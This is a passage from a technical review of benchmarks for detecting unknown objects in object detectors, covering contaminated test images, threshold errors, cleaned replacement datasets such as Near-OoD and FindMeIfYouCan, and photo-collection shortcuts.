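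Part of the gap may arise because He and colleagues removed whole flagged images, including every other detection in them. Known objects that the audit had not counted could change the result because the filter accepts nearly all of them. Extra hallucinations would have little effect if the filter accepted them at its usual rate. The flagged images would need to contain roughly 90 to 130 detections of known objects beyond the 220, or about one more per image, to reach 9.85 points at the KNN filter's acceptance rates.

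A different detector found the 220 objects, so they may also not match the tested detector's detections. If the PASCAL-VOC detector missed some of them, π is smaller than 12.75% and the mismatch grows. If it detected fewer than about 81% of them, the 220 objects could not account for a 9.85-point inflation even with a perfect filter.

He and colleagues give the same 104 images and 220 objects for two different class lists, which is also odd. PASCAL-VOC includes chairs, bottles, sofas and dining tables, which are unknown objects for a BDD100K detector. BDD100K includes traffic lights and traffic signs, which are unknown for a PASCAL-VOC detector. The lists share only people, cars, buses, trains, bicycles and motorcycles. Perhaps the audit counted only these shared classes, which would explain the identical totals. It could also explain the high PASCAL-VOC figure, because removing a flagged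 photograph of a person in a kitchen would also remove correct PASCAL-VOC detections of a table, two chairs and a bottle that were not counted in the 220. The published numbers cannot confirm this guess. Until someone repeats the count separately for each class list, 6 to 7 points is a safer estimate for PASCAL-VOC than 9.85.

Whichever figure is right, the stray objects do not explain why filters perform so badly on YOLO. Correcting for them would lower the KNN filter's FPR95 on PASCAL-VOC from 53.76% to about 48% under the formula, or 44% under the reported inflation. The energy filter's FPR95 of 93.07% would barely change under the formula.

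### People and dining tables

Montoya and colleagues independently found the same kind of error using a different method. They first removed images whose existing labels included a known class, then searched the rest by hand for unlabeled known objects. They report 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables, and 4 with other known classes. Some of the table images also show people, so the total is at most 252, which is no more than 9.4% of the 2,691 unknown-only images in the PASCAL-VOC version.

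The dining tables show how a manual check like the one by Du and colleagues can miss such an error. The labels in these photographs name the spoons, glasses and food, but not the table underneath. Someone who selects images by their labels or main subject can notice a pizza and overlook the table, while a PASCAL-VOC detector finds the table because it is trained to detect tables.

For BDD100K, which has no table class, Montoya and colleagues removed only images with people. They removed 7 of the 1,880 MS-COCO images (0.4%) and 66 of the 1,761 OpenImages images (3.7%), leaving 1,873 and 1,695. The MS-COCO set for BDD100K is therefore largely free of the error, so the OpenImages audit is a poor guide to it.

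The two groups partly disagree about what the stray objects are. He and colleagues show cars, while Montoya and colleagues list overlapping categories that include people, tables, boats, potted plants and a cat, but not cars. The groups may have used slightly different files, and small cars are easy to miss by eye.

Images that show only part of a person can be ambiguous. If a driving detector reports a "pedestrian" in a photograph of a hand holding an apple, one could call the box correct, because the hand belongs to a person, or a hallucination, because no pedestrian is in view. Montoya and colleagues remove such images. This is reasonable for a test set that should contain only clear cases, but part of the count then depends on how strictly one reads the class names.

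### The same error in ImageNet tests

Researchers who work on image classifiers had met this problem earlier. They usually take their known classes from ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000, so it is difficult to find photographs that contain none of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common unknown-only test sets. Known objects appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species, but in only 4.9% of those from OpenImage-O. OpenImage-O comes from the same source as the detection benchmark's OpenImages set, and its share is close to the 5.62% that He and colleagues found with a much shorter class list.

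Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two causes. In *categorical* contamination, a whole class in the supposedly unknown collection overlaps with a known class, as "hayfield" in Places does with the ImageNet class "hay". Comparing the class lists can reveal this. In *incidental* contamination, the class itself doesn't overlap with a known one, but a known object appears in the picture, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky. Finding this requires inspecting the images. The unlabelled dining tables are incidental contamination, while an OpenImages photograph labelled "boat" is categorical contamination for a PASCAL-VOC detector.

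One of their examples shows how a stronger model can score worse than a weaker one. A photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, has oranges in the background. Oranges are an ImageNet class, but flying foxes are not. A Vision Transformer, the stronger of two classifiers, recognises the oranges with high confidence, so its filter accepts the image and the test records an error. The weaker ResNet-50 wrongly labels the image "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is so low that its filter rejects the image, which the test counts as a success.

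Bitterwolf and colleagues responded by building NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 unknown classes. They inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions beside it to remind them which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to look for. They excluded doubtful cases. For example, a Sumatran orangutan cannot serve as an unknown object because the ImageNet class includes the word "orangutan", even though the scientific name given for the class refers only to the Bornean species.

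*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) points out that NINCO's photographs, though carefully inspected, come from outside ImageNet, so a filter can still exploit differences between the collections. It therefore draws its unknown images from ImageNet's own validation set, in which an earlier relabelling project had flagged 2,597 of 50,000 images as fitting none of the 1,000 classes.

### Does the error change the ranking of methods?

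If all filters run on the same detector and keep the same share of the stray known objects, their ranking stays the same, because the measured FPR95, 0.95π + (1 − π)F, rises with the true FPR95, F. But the differences between filters shrink to 1 − π times their true size. With π at 13%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.7. On a set like Species, where more than half the images contain known objects, it would appear as little more than 4.

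The ImageNet results follow this pattern. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared MSP with the Mahalanobis filter on the same Vision Transformer before and after cleaning the test sets. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for Mahalanobis. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Mahalanobis improved more on all four sets they tested, so the uncleaned images had hidden part of its advantage.

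Stray known objects can change the ranking of filters that treat them differently. Suppose they make up 13% of detections. Filter A accepts 50% of hallucinations and 95% of the stray objects, which gives a measured FPR95 of 55.9%. Filter B accepts 53% of hallucinations but only 60% of the stray objects, perhaps because it responds to the style of the photograph, and its measured FPR95 is 53.9%. B gets the better score only because it rejects more real objects, such as cars. SAFE may benefit in this way, since Lee and colleagues found that it often recognises the photo collection instead of the object. The effect is limited, though. At this level of contamination, two filters must differ by nearly 7 points in how often they accept stray objects to offset a 1-point difference in how often they accept hallucinations.

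Du and colleagues tested released Faster R-CNN models on the original images, and Montoya and colleagues tested the same models on the cleaned ones. These are their published FPR95 values for BDD100K, in percent.

| Method | MS-COCO, original | MS-COCO, cleaned | OpenImages, original | OpenImages, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.94 | 77.7 | 79.04 | 76.8 |
| Energy | 60.06 | 64.4 | 54.97 | 60.3 |
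| Mahalanobis | 57.66 | 48.8 | 60.16 | 51.5 |
| VOS | 44.27 | 49.1 | 35.54 | 38.5 |

On OpenImages, energy beats Mahalanobis by 5 points before cleaning and loses to it by 9 points afterwards. The cleaning doesn't explain this reversal, because the MS-COCO results shift by about as much even though Montoya and colleagues removed only 7 of 1,880 images there, too few to plausibly move Mahalanobis by 9 points. Energy and VOS even got worse, although removing correctly detected people should lower FPR95. The shifts must come mostly from other differences between the two studies, such as the confidence threshold or how each group implemented the filters.

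Answering this directly would require scoring several filters on one detector, with and without the flagged images, and reporting each filter separately. He and colleagues had what they needed for this comparison but give only one inflation figure per detector. For now, the formula and the ImageNet results suggest that large gaps between filters on the detection benchmark are real and somewhat understated, but that a lead of one or two points could disappear or reverse once the stray objects are removed.

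## What happens when the threshold is set on noisy data?

Researchers set a filter's threshold on the known-class images, so mistakes in those images change how strict the filter is. He and colleagues call an unlabelled unknown object in a known-class image a *Type 2* error, the counterpart of a known object in an unknown-only image. Suppose a PASCAL-VOC photograph of a tourist has a camel in the background. PASCAL-VOC has no camel class, so the camel is unlabelled. The detector calls it a "horse", and the filter correctly rejects the box. But the benchmark treats every detection on a known-class image as known, so the rejection counts towards the 5% of known detections that the filter may lose. To stay at 5%, the researcher has to loosen the threshold, which lets more hallucinations through on the unknown-only images.

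Lee and colleagues show examples from the benchmark's known-class images in which PLUM rejects a box on an unknown object and keeps the known objects around it. The benchmark counts these rejections as false alarms.

### The distance-to-centre argument

He et al. explain the effect with a simple distance filter. A high score means a box is unfamiliar, so the filter rejects boxes that score at or above the threshold.

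1. The detector runs on the known-class images, and each detected box gives a feature vector.
2. The average of all these vectors is the centre c.
3. The score of a box with features f is its straight-line distance to the centre, ‖f − c‖.
4. The threshold τ is the radius of a circle around c. The filter keeps the boxes inside the circle and rejects the rest.
5. The researcher starts with a circle that holds nearly every box and shrinks it past one box at a time, until 5% of the boxes lie outside. Call this radius τ₁.

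Now suppose the next box inward contains a camel. Shrinking the circle past it would push the rejected share above 5%, so the researcher has to stop at τ₁. If someone had labelled the camel as unknown, rejecting it would count as correct, and the circle could shrink further. The missing label therefore leaves the circle too large. A camel that already lies outside τ₁ has the same effect, because it counts toward the 5% in place of a known object.

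He and colleagues note that the proof carries over easily to BAM and the Mahalanobis filter. It applies to any filter because it uses only the order of the scores. The result does depend on where the camel's score falls in that order. If the camel's features lie close to the centre, the filter keeps the box and the camel uses up none of the 5%. Such a camel makes the threshold slightly stricter, because it adds to the total from which the 5% is calculated. The threshold becomes too loose only when the filter rejects the unknown objects in these images more often than the known ones.

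### Forty unknown objects in a thousand detections

Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections on known-class images, of which 960 are known objects and 40 are unknown objects with the highest filter scores. The filter is allowed to reject 50 boxes. The unknown objects account for 40 of those rejections, so the filter rejects only 10 known objects and keeps 99% of them. With correct labels, it could have rejected 48 known objects, or 5%. FPR95 is then higher than it should be, because the filter keeps 99% of known objects instead of 95%.

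More generally, let ε be the share of unknown objects among the detections, r the share of those that the filter rejects, and a the share of known objects that it rejects. The threshold makes the total rejected share 5%, so

εr + (1 − ε)a = 0.05, and a = (0.05 − εr) / (1 − ε).

With ε = 0.04 and r = 1, a is 1.04%, as in the example. If the filter rejects only half of the unknown objects, a is 3.1%.

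Statisticians have studied the same problem outside computer vision. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, consider a test that compares each new item with a reference set of normal items, such as legitimate bank transactions, and flags the item if few reference items look as unusual. Their reference set contains n₀ normal items and n₁ unnoticed outliers. If α is the intended false alarm rate and F₁ is the expected share of those outliers that fall on the normal side of the threshold, then

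false alarm rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − F₁).

With α = 0.05, n₀ = 960, n₁ = 40 and F₁ = 0, the bound is 1.05%, which agrees with the example. In experiments on nine datasets, Bashari and colleagues found that contaminated reference data consistently made the test too cautious, so it missed outliers. The opposite can happen if the outliers look more normal than the normal items, but the researchers consider this less common in practice.

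How far FPR95 rises depends on how much the scores of known and unknown objects overlap. The table below assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that unknown objects score 2 higher on average in both the known-class and unknown-only images.

| Unknown objects among detections on known-class images | Known objects rejected | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 36% |
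| 2% | 3.9% | 41% |
| 4% | 2.9% | 46% |

A few unlabelled objects can therefore make a fairly good filter's result 5 to 10 points worse. The 99% example is more extreme than the last row because it assumes the filter rejects all 40 unknown objects. A filter that good would probably also reject most hallucinations in the unknown-only images, so the looser threshold would do less damage.

Unknown objects in the known-class images hardly affect the threshold of a weak filter. The energy filter on YOLO rejects only about 7% of hallucinations. If it rejected the same share of these unknown objects, and they made up 4% of the detections, it would still reject 4.9% of known objects. Type 2 errors therefore can't explain why the energy filter does so badly on YOLO.

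### How common are these objects?

He et al. considered it impractical to check every prediction by hand, since their detectors made nearly 200,000 on BDD100K and nearly 20,000 on PASCAL-VOC. Instead, they used a pre-trained model to estimate how many known and unknown objects the images contain.

| | BDD100K | PASCAL-VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Known-class test images | 10,000 | 4,952 |
| Known objects | 185,945 | 12,648 |
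| Unknown objects | 8,129 | 746 |
| Images with at least one unknown object | 1,652 (16.52%) | 430 (8.69%) |

These figures count objects in the images, but an unknown object affects the threshold only if the tested detector draws a box around it. If the detector draws no box around a dog on the pavement, the filter has nothing to reject. The counts therefore give only an upper bound on the effect.

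Lee and colleagues' detection counts for Faster R-CNN allow a rough estimate of the limit. If every unknown object caused exactly one detection, unknown objects would make up 3.9% of detections on BDD100K and 4.3% on PASCAL-VOC, close to the example's 40 in 1,000. If the filter rejected all of them, it could reject only 1.1% of known objects on BDD100K and 0.7% on PASCAL-VOC.

The true effect is probably much smaller. The BDD100K detector finds nothing on about half of the benchmark's unknown-only images, so it probably draws no box around many unknown objects. If it drew boxes around half of the unknown objects and the filter rejected half of those boxes, the filter would keep about 96% of known objects, not 99%.

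The counts are also uncertain because He and colleagues do not report a manual check. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, trained annotators re-examined 474 images that the relabelling project it builds on had marked as belonging to none of the 1,000 classes. Using image searches and comparisons with similar classes, they found a known object in 197 of the images (41.6%), confirmed 205 as unknown and could not decide on the other 72. The detection counts could be too high for the same reason, but they could also be too low. The model found no unknown object in five out of six BDD100K street scenes, yet most streets have bins, benches or lamp posts, so it must have missed many such objects or counted only certain classes.

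The data has other impurities besides unknown objects. Lee and colleagues' detector made 17,155 detections on PASCAL-VOC images in which the model of He and colleagues counted 12,648 known objects. At least 4,500 boxes, about a quarter, therefore have no counted known object of their own. Some must be second boxes on the same object, and others may be on known objects that the model missed, on unknown objects or on empty background. A background box that the filter rejects loosens the threshold just as a box on an unknown object does, but the counts of Type 2 errors don't include it.

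### Fixing the threshold

He and colleagues recommend labelling the unknown objects that the detector responds to, so that a correct rejection counts as correct. Only the boxes with the highest scores determine the threshold, so only those need labelling. Similarly, in Bashari and colleagues' Label-Trim method, a person inspects a fixed number of the most unusual reference items, for example 50, and removes only the true outliers. For PASCAL-VOC, the top 5% of Lee and colleagues' detections is 858 boxes. Even if all 746 unknown objects were among the highest scores, a person would need to inspect fewer than 1,600 boxes to find the correct threshold. BDD100K would require inspecting more than 10,000, but a random sample of the images would give a good estimate.

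In a footnote, He and colleagues suggest an easier alternative: counting every unlabelled object as unknown. However, annotators also leave some known objects unlabelled. CAM2, a university project whose guidelines are mostly copied from PASCAL-VOC 2007, tells annotators to skip objects that are very small, less than 10–20% visible, or impossible for them to identify. If a detector correctly finds a distant car that the annotator skipped, the footnote's rule would count that car as unknown. Filters tend to reject small and cut-off objects most often, so the rule would remove many difficult known objects from the calculation and make the threshold too strict.

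### Odd-looking birds

He et al. illustrate Type 2 errors with photographs of camels and penguins. The penguins are a doubtful choice because they belong to the PASCAL-VOC class "bird". A filter that rejects a penguin labelled "bird" is wrong, though the error is understandable because penguins look unlike most birds in the training images.

He et al. treat such atypical known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, as a separate problem, which they call "ID outliers". A KNN filter often scores these birds as very unfamiliar, sometimes more so than most real unknown objects. To keep 95% of the detections on known-class images, the researcher has to raise the threshold far enough to include many of these birds, which also lets through unknown objects with lower scores.

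To estimate the effect, He and colleagues removed the atypical objects and computed FPR95 again. They identified these objects by measuring distances between features within each class and using box plots to find the outliers. A box plot shows the range containing the middle half of the values, and by convention a value is an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times the width of that range beyond either end. For example, if the middle half of the birds have distances between 0.2 and 0.4, a bird with a distance above 0.7 is an outlier.

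These results are for YOLOv10 trained on PASCAL-VOC, with unknown images from OpenImages. SCALE is a filter that rescales the network's features before computing an energy score.

| Filter | FPR95 with atypical objects | FPR95 without them | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 93.07% | 93.01% | −0.1 |
| Highest raw score | 92.20% | 92.08% | −0.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.57% | 84.10% | −0.5 |
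| MSP | 71.64% | 67.97% | −3.7 |
| SCALE | 68.03% | 62.96% | −5.1 |
| BAM | 53.06% | 44.79% | −8.3 |
| KNN | 53.76% | 44.67% | −9.1 |

KNN and BAM improve by 8 to 9 points, while the energy filter barely changes. The two best filters also swap ranks, but the gaps between them are too small to matter.

### Is it fair to remove them?

Removing the known objects that a filter finds hardest automatically lowers its FPR95. In a test with 1,000 detections of real known objects, the filter rejects the 50 with the highest scores at the 95% setting. If the top 30 are deleted from the test, the filter can reject about 48 of the remaining 970 and still keep 95%, so the new threshold lies below the 78th-highest score of the original 1,000. The filter now keeps only 92% of the original detections, but the result is still called FPR95. With the bell curves used above, this lowers FPR95 from 36% to 28%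 without any change to the filter, which is almost as large as the improvement for KNN.

Bashari and colleagues warn against the same step, which they call Naive-Trim. Unlike Label-Trim, it deletes the most unusual reference items without anyone checking them first. This also removes normal items, so the test raises more false alarms than intended.

The removal rule may also favour some filters over others. He and colleagues identify atypical objects by distance, citing the paper that introduced the KNN filter for the technique, so the rule tends to delete the boxes that KNN scores worst. The energy filter's results support this suspicion. That filter is close to random guessing, so it accepts about the same share of known and unknown objects. If the deletion had lowered the share of known objects it keeps by 3 points, its FPR95 would also have fallen by about 3 points. It fell by 0.06, so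 most of the deleted objects must have had ordinary energy scores.

Other results suggest that the bias is only part of the explanation. Mahalanobis also measures distance, yet it improved by only half a point. In the extended study, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the two replacement test sets, Near-OoD and Far-OoD, using detectors they had retrained to report fewer unknown objects. KNN improved by 10 to 16 points, but MSP, which doesn't use distances, also improved by 7 to 14. More than one kind of filter therefore flags many of the deleted objects as unusual, as one would expect of strange birds. These percentages come from small samples, though. On BDD100K with Near-OoD, the retrained detector produced only 133 hallucinations, so MSP's 14-point gain amounts to 19 boxes.

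The table also does not show whether the deleted objects were Type 2 errors or atypical known objects. A box plot of the features of detected "horses" would mark a camel as readily as an odd-looking horse, so the rule could correct the test by deleting the camel but also make it easier by deleting the horse. He and colleagues do not report how many objects they deleted or how many of those were known, so the 9 points for KNN could come partly from each effect.

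He and colleagues recommend reporting both the original result and the one without atypical objects, which is reasonable as long as readers use them for different purposes. A large gap between the two shows that a small group of unusual detections largely determines the threshold. In that case, more varied training images might help, as might a better filter such as PLUM, which sets separate thresholds by box size. But the result without atypical objects does not show how a filter would perform on the road, where the system must still detect a pedestrian in a bulky costume. That result would be more informative if reported with the number of deleted objects and the share of all real known objects that the filter keeps at the new threshold.

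## What do cleaned benchmarks measure?

In 2025, two groups replaced the standard benchmark's unknown-only images with cleaner ones, aiming to remove stray known objects such as cars and dining tables. He et al. built Near-OoD and Far-OoD, on which they count hallucinations. Montoya et al. built FindMeIfYouCan, which also counts the unknown objects that a detector overlooks. Both projects still take the known and unknown images from different photo collections, as the standard benchmark does, so a filter can score well by telling the collections apart.

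### Near-OoD and Far-OoD

Near-OoD and Far-OoD each have about 1,000 images from OpenImages V7. Near-OoD contains objects that resemble the known classes. Far-OoD contains less similar objects and some images with no recognisable object, so any box predicted in those images is a hallucination on background.

For the conference version, He and colleagues ran a YOLO model trained on OpenImages V7 on the candidate images, discarded those in which it found indisputable known objects, and inspected the rest by hand. The extended version by Wu and colleagues uses YOLOE, an *open-vocabulary* detector, which searches an image for classes named in a text prompt. They prompt YOLOE with the known classes and reject any image in which it detects one with a confidence of at least 0.25. They describe the manual check as optional.

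Prompting makes the procedure easier to repeat for a new class list. OpenImages spreads people over many labels, such as "woman", "human face" and "human arm", so anyone using a model with those classes has to match each label to "pedestrian". With YOLOE, one prompt may be enough.

The drawback is that YOLOE has no more accurate label for an unknown object if the prompts contain only known classes. A model trained on OpenImages can label a camel "camel", while YOLOE may label it "horse" with a confidence above 0.25, which causes the automatic check to remove the image. The images removed this way are those that look most like a known class, so the check may remove some of the hardest cases from Near-OoD, and a manual check of the remaining images would not restore them.

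Known objects that the checking model misses stay in the set. He and colleagues found known objects in roughly 6% of the images in the old OpenImages set. If the candidate images contain them at the same rate and the model catches four out of five of these images, a finished set of 1,000 would still include about 13 such images, with perhaps 25 known objects in total. The tested detector will probably miss many of the same objects, because small or half-hidden objects are hard for any model to detect. However, a driving detector trained on many distant cars may find some that a general-purpose model misses.

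These leftovers matter more as detectors improve, so a manual check is most useful for the results that look best. In the extended version, the unmodified BDD100K detector makes 666 detections on Far-OoD. If 20 of them were real cars and pedestrians, the count would be only 3% too high. After retraining to ignore unknown objects, the detector makes 85 detections. If the same 20 were still among them, they would be almost a quarter of the total.

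Counts from the two versions are also not interchangeable. The two versions report the following detection counts for the same kind of YOLOv10 detector, trained on BDD100K and followed by a KNN filter.

| | Near-OoD, 2025 version | Near-OoD, extended version | Far-OoD, 2025 version | Far-OoD, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 708 | 701 | 641 | 666 |
| Detector and KNN filter | 297 | 363 | 290 | 371 |
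| Share that the filter accepts | 42% | 52% | 45% | 56% |

The detector's counts hardly change, but the filter accepts about 10 points more. New images alone are unlikely to explain this, so the filter or its threshold probably changed too. A comparison of detectors should use figures from only one version.

The number of detections differs less between Near-OoD and Far-OoD for the BDD100K driving detector than for the PASCAL-VOC one. In the 2025 version, the PASCAL-VOC detector makes 991 detections on Near-OoD and 431 on Far-OoD, while the BDD100K detector makes 708 and 641. He et al. chose the images by meaning and by "empirical difficulty", but they don't explain how they measured difficulty. If they preferred images on which detectors make mistakes, that would partly explain the higher counts on Near-OoD.

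They also describe only two sets in total, although they test two detectors with different class lists. If they test both detectors on the same images, those images should contain no objects from either list. Horses, cows and dogs are PASCAL-VOC classes, so the driving detector would never be tested on the horse on the road.

### FindMeIfYouCan

Montoya and colleagues cleaned the standard benchmark by hand and then sorted the images by how much their objects resemble the known classes. For PASCAL-VOC, they listed similar classes, such as zebra for horse, fox for dog, leopard for cat and laptop for television. They put images containing a listed class into a *near* set and the others into a *far* set. They checked each assignment by eye and added images from the training sets of MS-COCO and OpenImages, which they inspected in the same way.

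Montoya and colleagues did not split the images for BDD100K. They compared the collections using CLIP, a model that maps similar images to nearby vectors. The unknown images were less similar to BDD100K than to PASCAL-VOC, so they called these images *farther*.

| Known classes | Set | Images from MS-COCO | Images from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | Near | 1,174 | 908 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Far | 938 | 1,179 |
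| BDD100K | Farther | 1,873 | 1,695 |

The near list pairs some objects with classes they look like, such as zebras with "horse". It pairs others with classes they often appear with, such as spoons, bowls and carrots with "dining table", and clothing with "person". Errors in the near sets may therefore come from an object's surroundings as well as its appearance.

Montoya and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, with and without VOS retraining, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. On YOLOv8, they could run only filters that use the class scores, because the network has no final features that belong to a single box. Their averages for feature-based filters therefore cover fewer detectors, which makes them harder to compare with the averages for score-based filters.

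### Found, confused or ignored

FPR95 considers only the boxes that the detector draws, and on one of the original image sets the detector drew none in 59% of the images. Montoya and colleagues therefore start from the labelled unknown objects. A box matches an object if their *intersection over union*, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is at least 0.5. Each unknown object then has one of three outcomes:

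- The detector draws a matching box and the filter marks it as unknown, so the system has found the object.
- The detector draws a matching box and the filter lets the known class stand, so the system has confused the object with a known one.
- The detector draws no matching box, so the system has ignored the object.

*Unknown recall* is the number of found objects divided by the number of labelled unknown objects. *Normalised open-set error* (nOSE) is the number of confused objects divided by the same total. If each object gets at most one box, the share of ignored objects is

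1 − unknown recall − nOSE.

Suppose a test set has 100 unknown objects and the detector draws boxes on 35. The filter marks 14 of these as unknown and accepts the other 21 as known classes. Unknown recall is 14%, nOSE is 21%, and the system misses 65% of the objects. A better filter might mark 25 of the 35 as unknown, which would raise recall to 25% and lower nOSE to 10%. The system would still miss 65%, because the filter only sorts objects the detector has already boxed and so can't change the sum of recall and nOSE.

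Suppose another detector draws boxes on only 10 of the 100 objects, and the filter accepts 6 of those boxes. If there are no other detections, the filter accepts 60% of the hallucinations in both cases (21 of 35 and 6 of 10), so FPR95 is the same. But recall falls from 14% to 4%, and the share of ignored objects rises from 65% to 90%.

Averaged over detectors and filters, the systems found about 14% of the unknown objects in the near sets. In the farther sets, they found about 3% with filters that use the class scores, alone or combined with features, and about 9% with filters that use only features. nOSE was also lower in the farther sets. Near objects are thus both easier to find and easier to confuse with known ones, because the detectors draw more boxes on them.

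FPR95 shows little of this. The table gives values in percent for Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC. All filters use the plain detector except VOS, which uses its own retrained one. ViM combines class scores with features. LaRD uses an intermediate layer of the network, and the table shows the best of three variants.

| Filter | MS-COCO, near | MS-COCO, far | OpenImages, near | OpenImages, far |
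|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.3 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 87.9 |
| Energy | 45.5 | 56.2 | 57.9 | 52.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 95.9 | 95.5 | 94.6 | 95.9 |
| ViM | 85.5 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 91.6 |
| VOS | 44.6 | 44.9 | 60.0 | 49.1 |
| LaRD | 81.7 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 89.2 |

The energy filter does 11 points worse on far objects than on near ones with MS-COCO, but 5 points better with OpenImages. No filter does consistently better on far objects by more than a few points, except VOS, and then only on OpenImages.

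Some filters do much better on the farther sets. ViM has an FPR95 of 39.3% on both, and LaRD has 15.8% with MS-COCO and 8.6% with OpenImages. The farther sets also use a different detector and different known images, so these results don't show that the filters reject very unfamiliar objects especially well. The Mahalanobis filter's FPR95 falls from about 95% to about 50% between the same two detectors, and Lee and colleagues measured a similar gap on the original, unsorted images. Only the comparison between the near and far sets uses the same detector for both.

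The new measures also depend on the labels. Correctly marking an unlabelled unknown object does not raise recall, and it counts as an error in *unknown precision*, the share of boxes marked unknown that match a labelled unknown object. Recall also weights every labelled object equally, even though a car can safely ignore a spoon but could be in danger if it ignores a cow, so the low recall in the farther sets doesn't translate directly into risk. Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting the old and new measures together, which seems right, since FPR95 at least does not need complete labels.

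### When a filter recognises the photo collection

The road scenes in BDD100K differ from the photographs in MS-COCO and OpenImages in camera, lighting, viewpoint and framing, even where no object is in view. A filter that rejected everything outside a road scene could score very well on any of these test sets, cleaned or not, without learning anything about unknown objects.

Box position alone partly distinguishes unknown-only images from known-class images. The transformer detector that Lee and colleagues tested on BDD100K produces boxes that touch the image border far more often on unknown-only images. A filter that ignored the pixels and treated border boxes as unknown would have an AUROC of about 65%.

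*Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop* (Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi, 2023) reports two tests of a Faster R-CNN detector trained on PASCAL-VOC. The first followed the usual practice of taking known objects from PASCAL-VOC and unknown ones from MS-COCO. The second took both from MS-COCO. ICONP, the paper's own filter, is a small network that learns from real examples of known and unknown objects.

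| Method | FPR95, two collections | FPR95, one collection | AUROC, two collections | AUROC, one collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.32% | 81.62% | 78.47% | 74.12% |
| Energy | 64.30% | 70.14% | 77.60% | 75.97% |
| Highest raw score | 63.88% | 69.62% | 77.66% | 75.96% |
| VOS | 49.11% | 81.70% | 87.54% | 74.44% |
| ICONP | 27.45% | 45.37% | 94.16% | 89.90% |

VOS's FPR95 was 15 points lower than the energy filter's in the first test but nearly 12 points higher in the second, where it was level with MSP's. ICONP's FPR95 also rose by 18 points, even though it was trained on real unknown objects.

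For example, suppose again that two bell curves of scores lie 2 units apart, which gives an FPR95 of 36%, and that 1 of those units comes from the object and the other from the unfamiliar style of the photograph. When both groups come from the new collection, the style lowers all the scores equally, so only the unit from the object separates them and FPR95 rises to 74%.

The second test does not isolate this effect. The detector learned its classes from PASCAL-VOC, so the known objects from MS-COCO differ more from its training data and may have less reliable features. That could make any filter worse and may explain the rise of 6 to 7 points for the three simple filters, but the extra loss for VOS needs another explanation.

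When Lee and colleagues ran their check with known objects from MS-COCO, where SAFE fell to the level of random guessing, the AUROC of VOS changed by only 0.1 points. It fell by 13 points in the study by Caldarella and colleagues. The studies used different versions of Faster R-CNN. Lee and colleagues also counted a known detection only if it matched a labelled object of the predicted class.

That rule could matter a great deal, because MS-COCO photographs often show known and unknown objects side by side. If the earlier study counted boxes on unknown objects in the known group, those boxes would have loosened the thresholds, most of all for the best filter. It is therefore unclear whether VOS leads because of the photo collections, but the evidence against SAFE is strong.

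PLUM did less well on the empty background boxes, where its AUROC for PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages was 73.5% instead of about 50%. Lee and colleagues had placed these boxes at random positions where they overlapped no detection.

Some of that excess may be legitimate. A box that overlaps no detection can still contain an object the detector missed, and detectors miss most unknown objects. The "empty" boxes on unknown-only images may therefore include parts of camels and pizzas, which a good filter should flag as unfamiliar. PLUM passed the check with known objects from MS-COCO, but that does not show whether the excess is legitimate, because Lee and colleagues did not repeat the check with OpenImages.

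Near-OoD and Far-OoD also come from OpenImages, so they share this weakness. It may have little effect on the KNN filter that He and colleagues use there. Lee and colleagues tested KNN on the object-free boxes from OpenImages and found it within 0.1 points of 50% for PASCAL-VOC and 4.2 points away for BDD100K, though they used Faster R-CNN, not YOLO.

A raw count of hallucinations from a detector without a filter involves no threshold set on known images, but it has the same problem. He and colleagues retrain their detectors using pictures of unknown objects from Caltech 256, another photo collection, so that the detector learns to treat these objects as background. A driving detector could do this by reporting fewer objects in any picture that doesn't look like the view from a car. Its hallucination count on OpenImages photographs would then fall, and its mAP on BDD100K would not reveal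 why. Running the retrained detector on ordinary photographs of cars and people would help to identify the reason. If it still finds them, it has learned more than how to tell driving images from other photographs, and has learned something about the objects themselves.

Caldarella and colleagues suggest collecting examples where the system will be used. A fleet of cars sends its detections to people who confirm or correct the filter's decision about whether an object is known or unknown, without drawing boxes or naming classes. ICONP then trains on these answers. In a simulation with MS-COCO images, its FPR95 on unknown classes absent from its training data fell from 40.38% after the first round to 25.00% after the fifth. Because the known and unknown examples come from the same source, learning to recognise the source helps the filter little.

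### Use of the cleaned sets in 2026

Wu and colleagues, who built Near-OoD and Far-OoD, continue to use them in their extended study. The PLUM paper by Lee and colleagues cites both cleaning projects but uses neither set of images. Its main comparison uses the standard benchmark, as do the supplement's results for a second detector and for different network layers. The supplement's additional checks address the photo collections but not the stray known objects.

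One likely reason is comparability. Lee and colleagues copied results for several older methods that had no public code, and those results exist only for the original images. Switching would have been fairly easy for the filters they ran themselves. Montoya and colleagues have published their images and used the same released Faster R-CNN models, so PLUM could run on FindMeIfYouCan without training a new detector. Lee and colleagues' results still include the images with stray people and dining tables, though one paper cannot show what the whole field does.

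## How is a detector trained to ignore look-alike objects?

Wu and colleagues change the detector itself so that it draws fewer boxes on unknown objects, rather than filtering the boxes afterward. They *fine-tune* a trained detector, which means they continue its training for a short time, and they add photographs of *look-alikes* to the training images. Look-alikes are unknown objects that resemble the known classes, and the paper's term for them is "proximal OoD". The detector is trained to treat everything in those photographs as background.

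Nobody can collect an example of every unknown object, so the method works only if training on a few thousand well-chosen ones also teaches the detector to ignore others. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that it does, and a simplified example shows why this is plausible.

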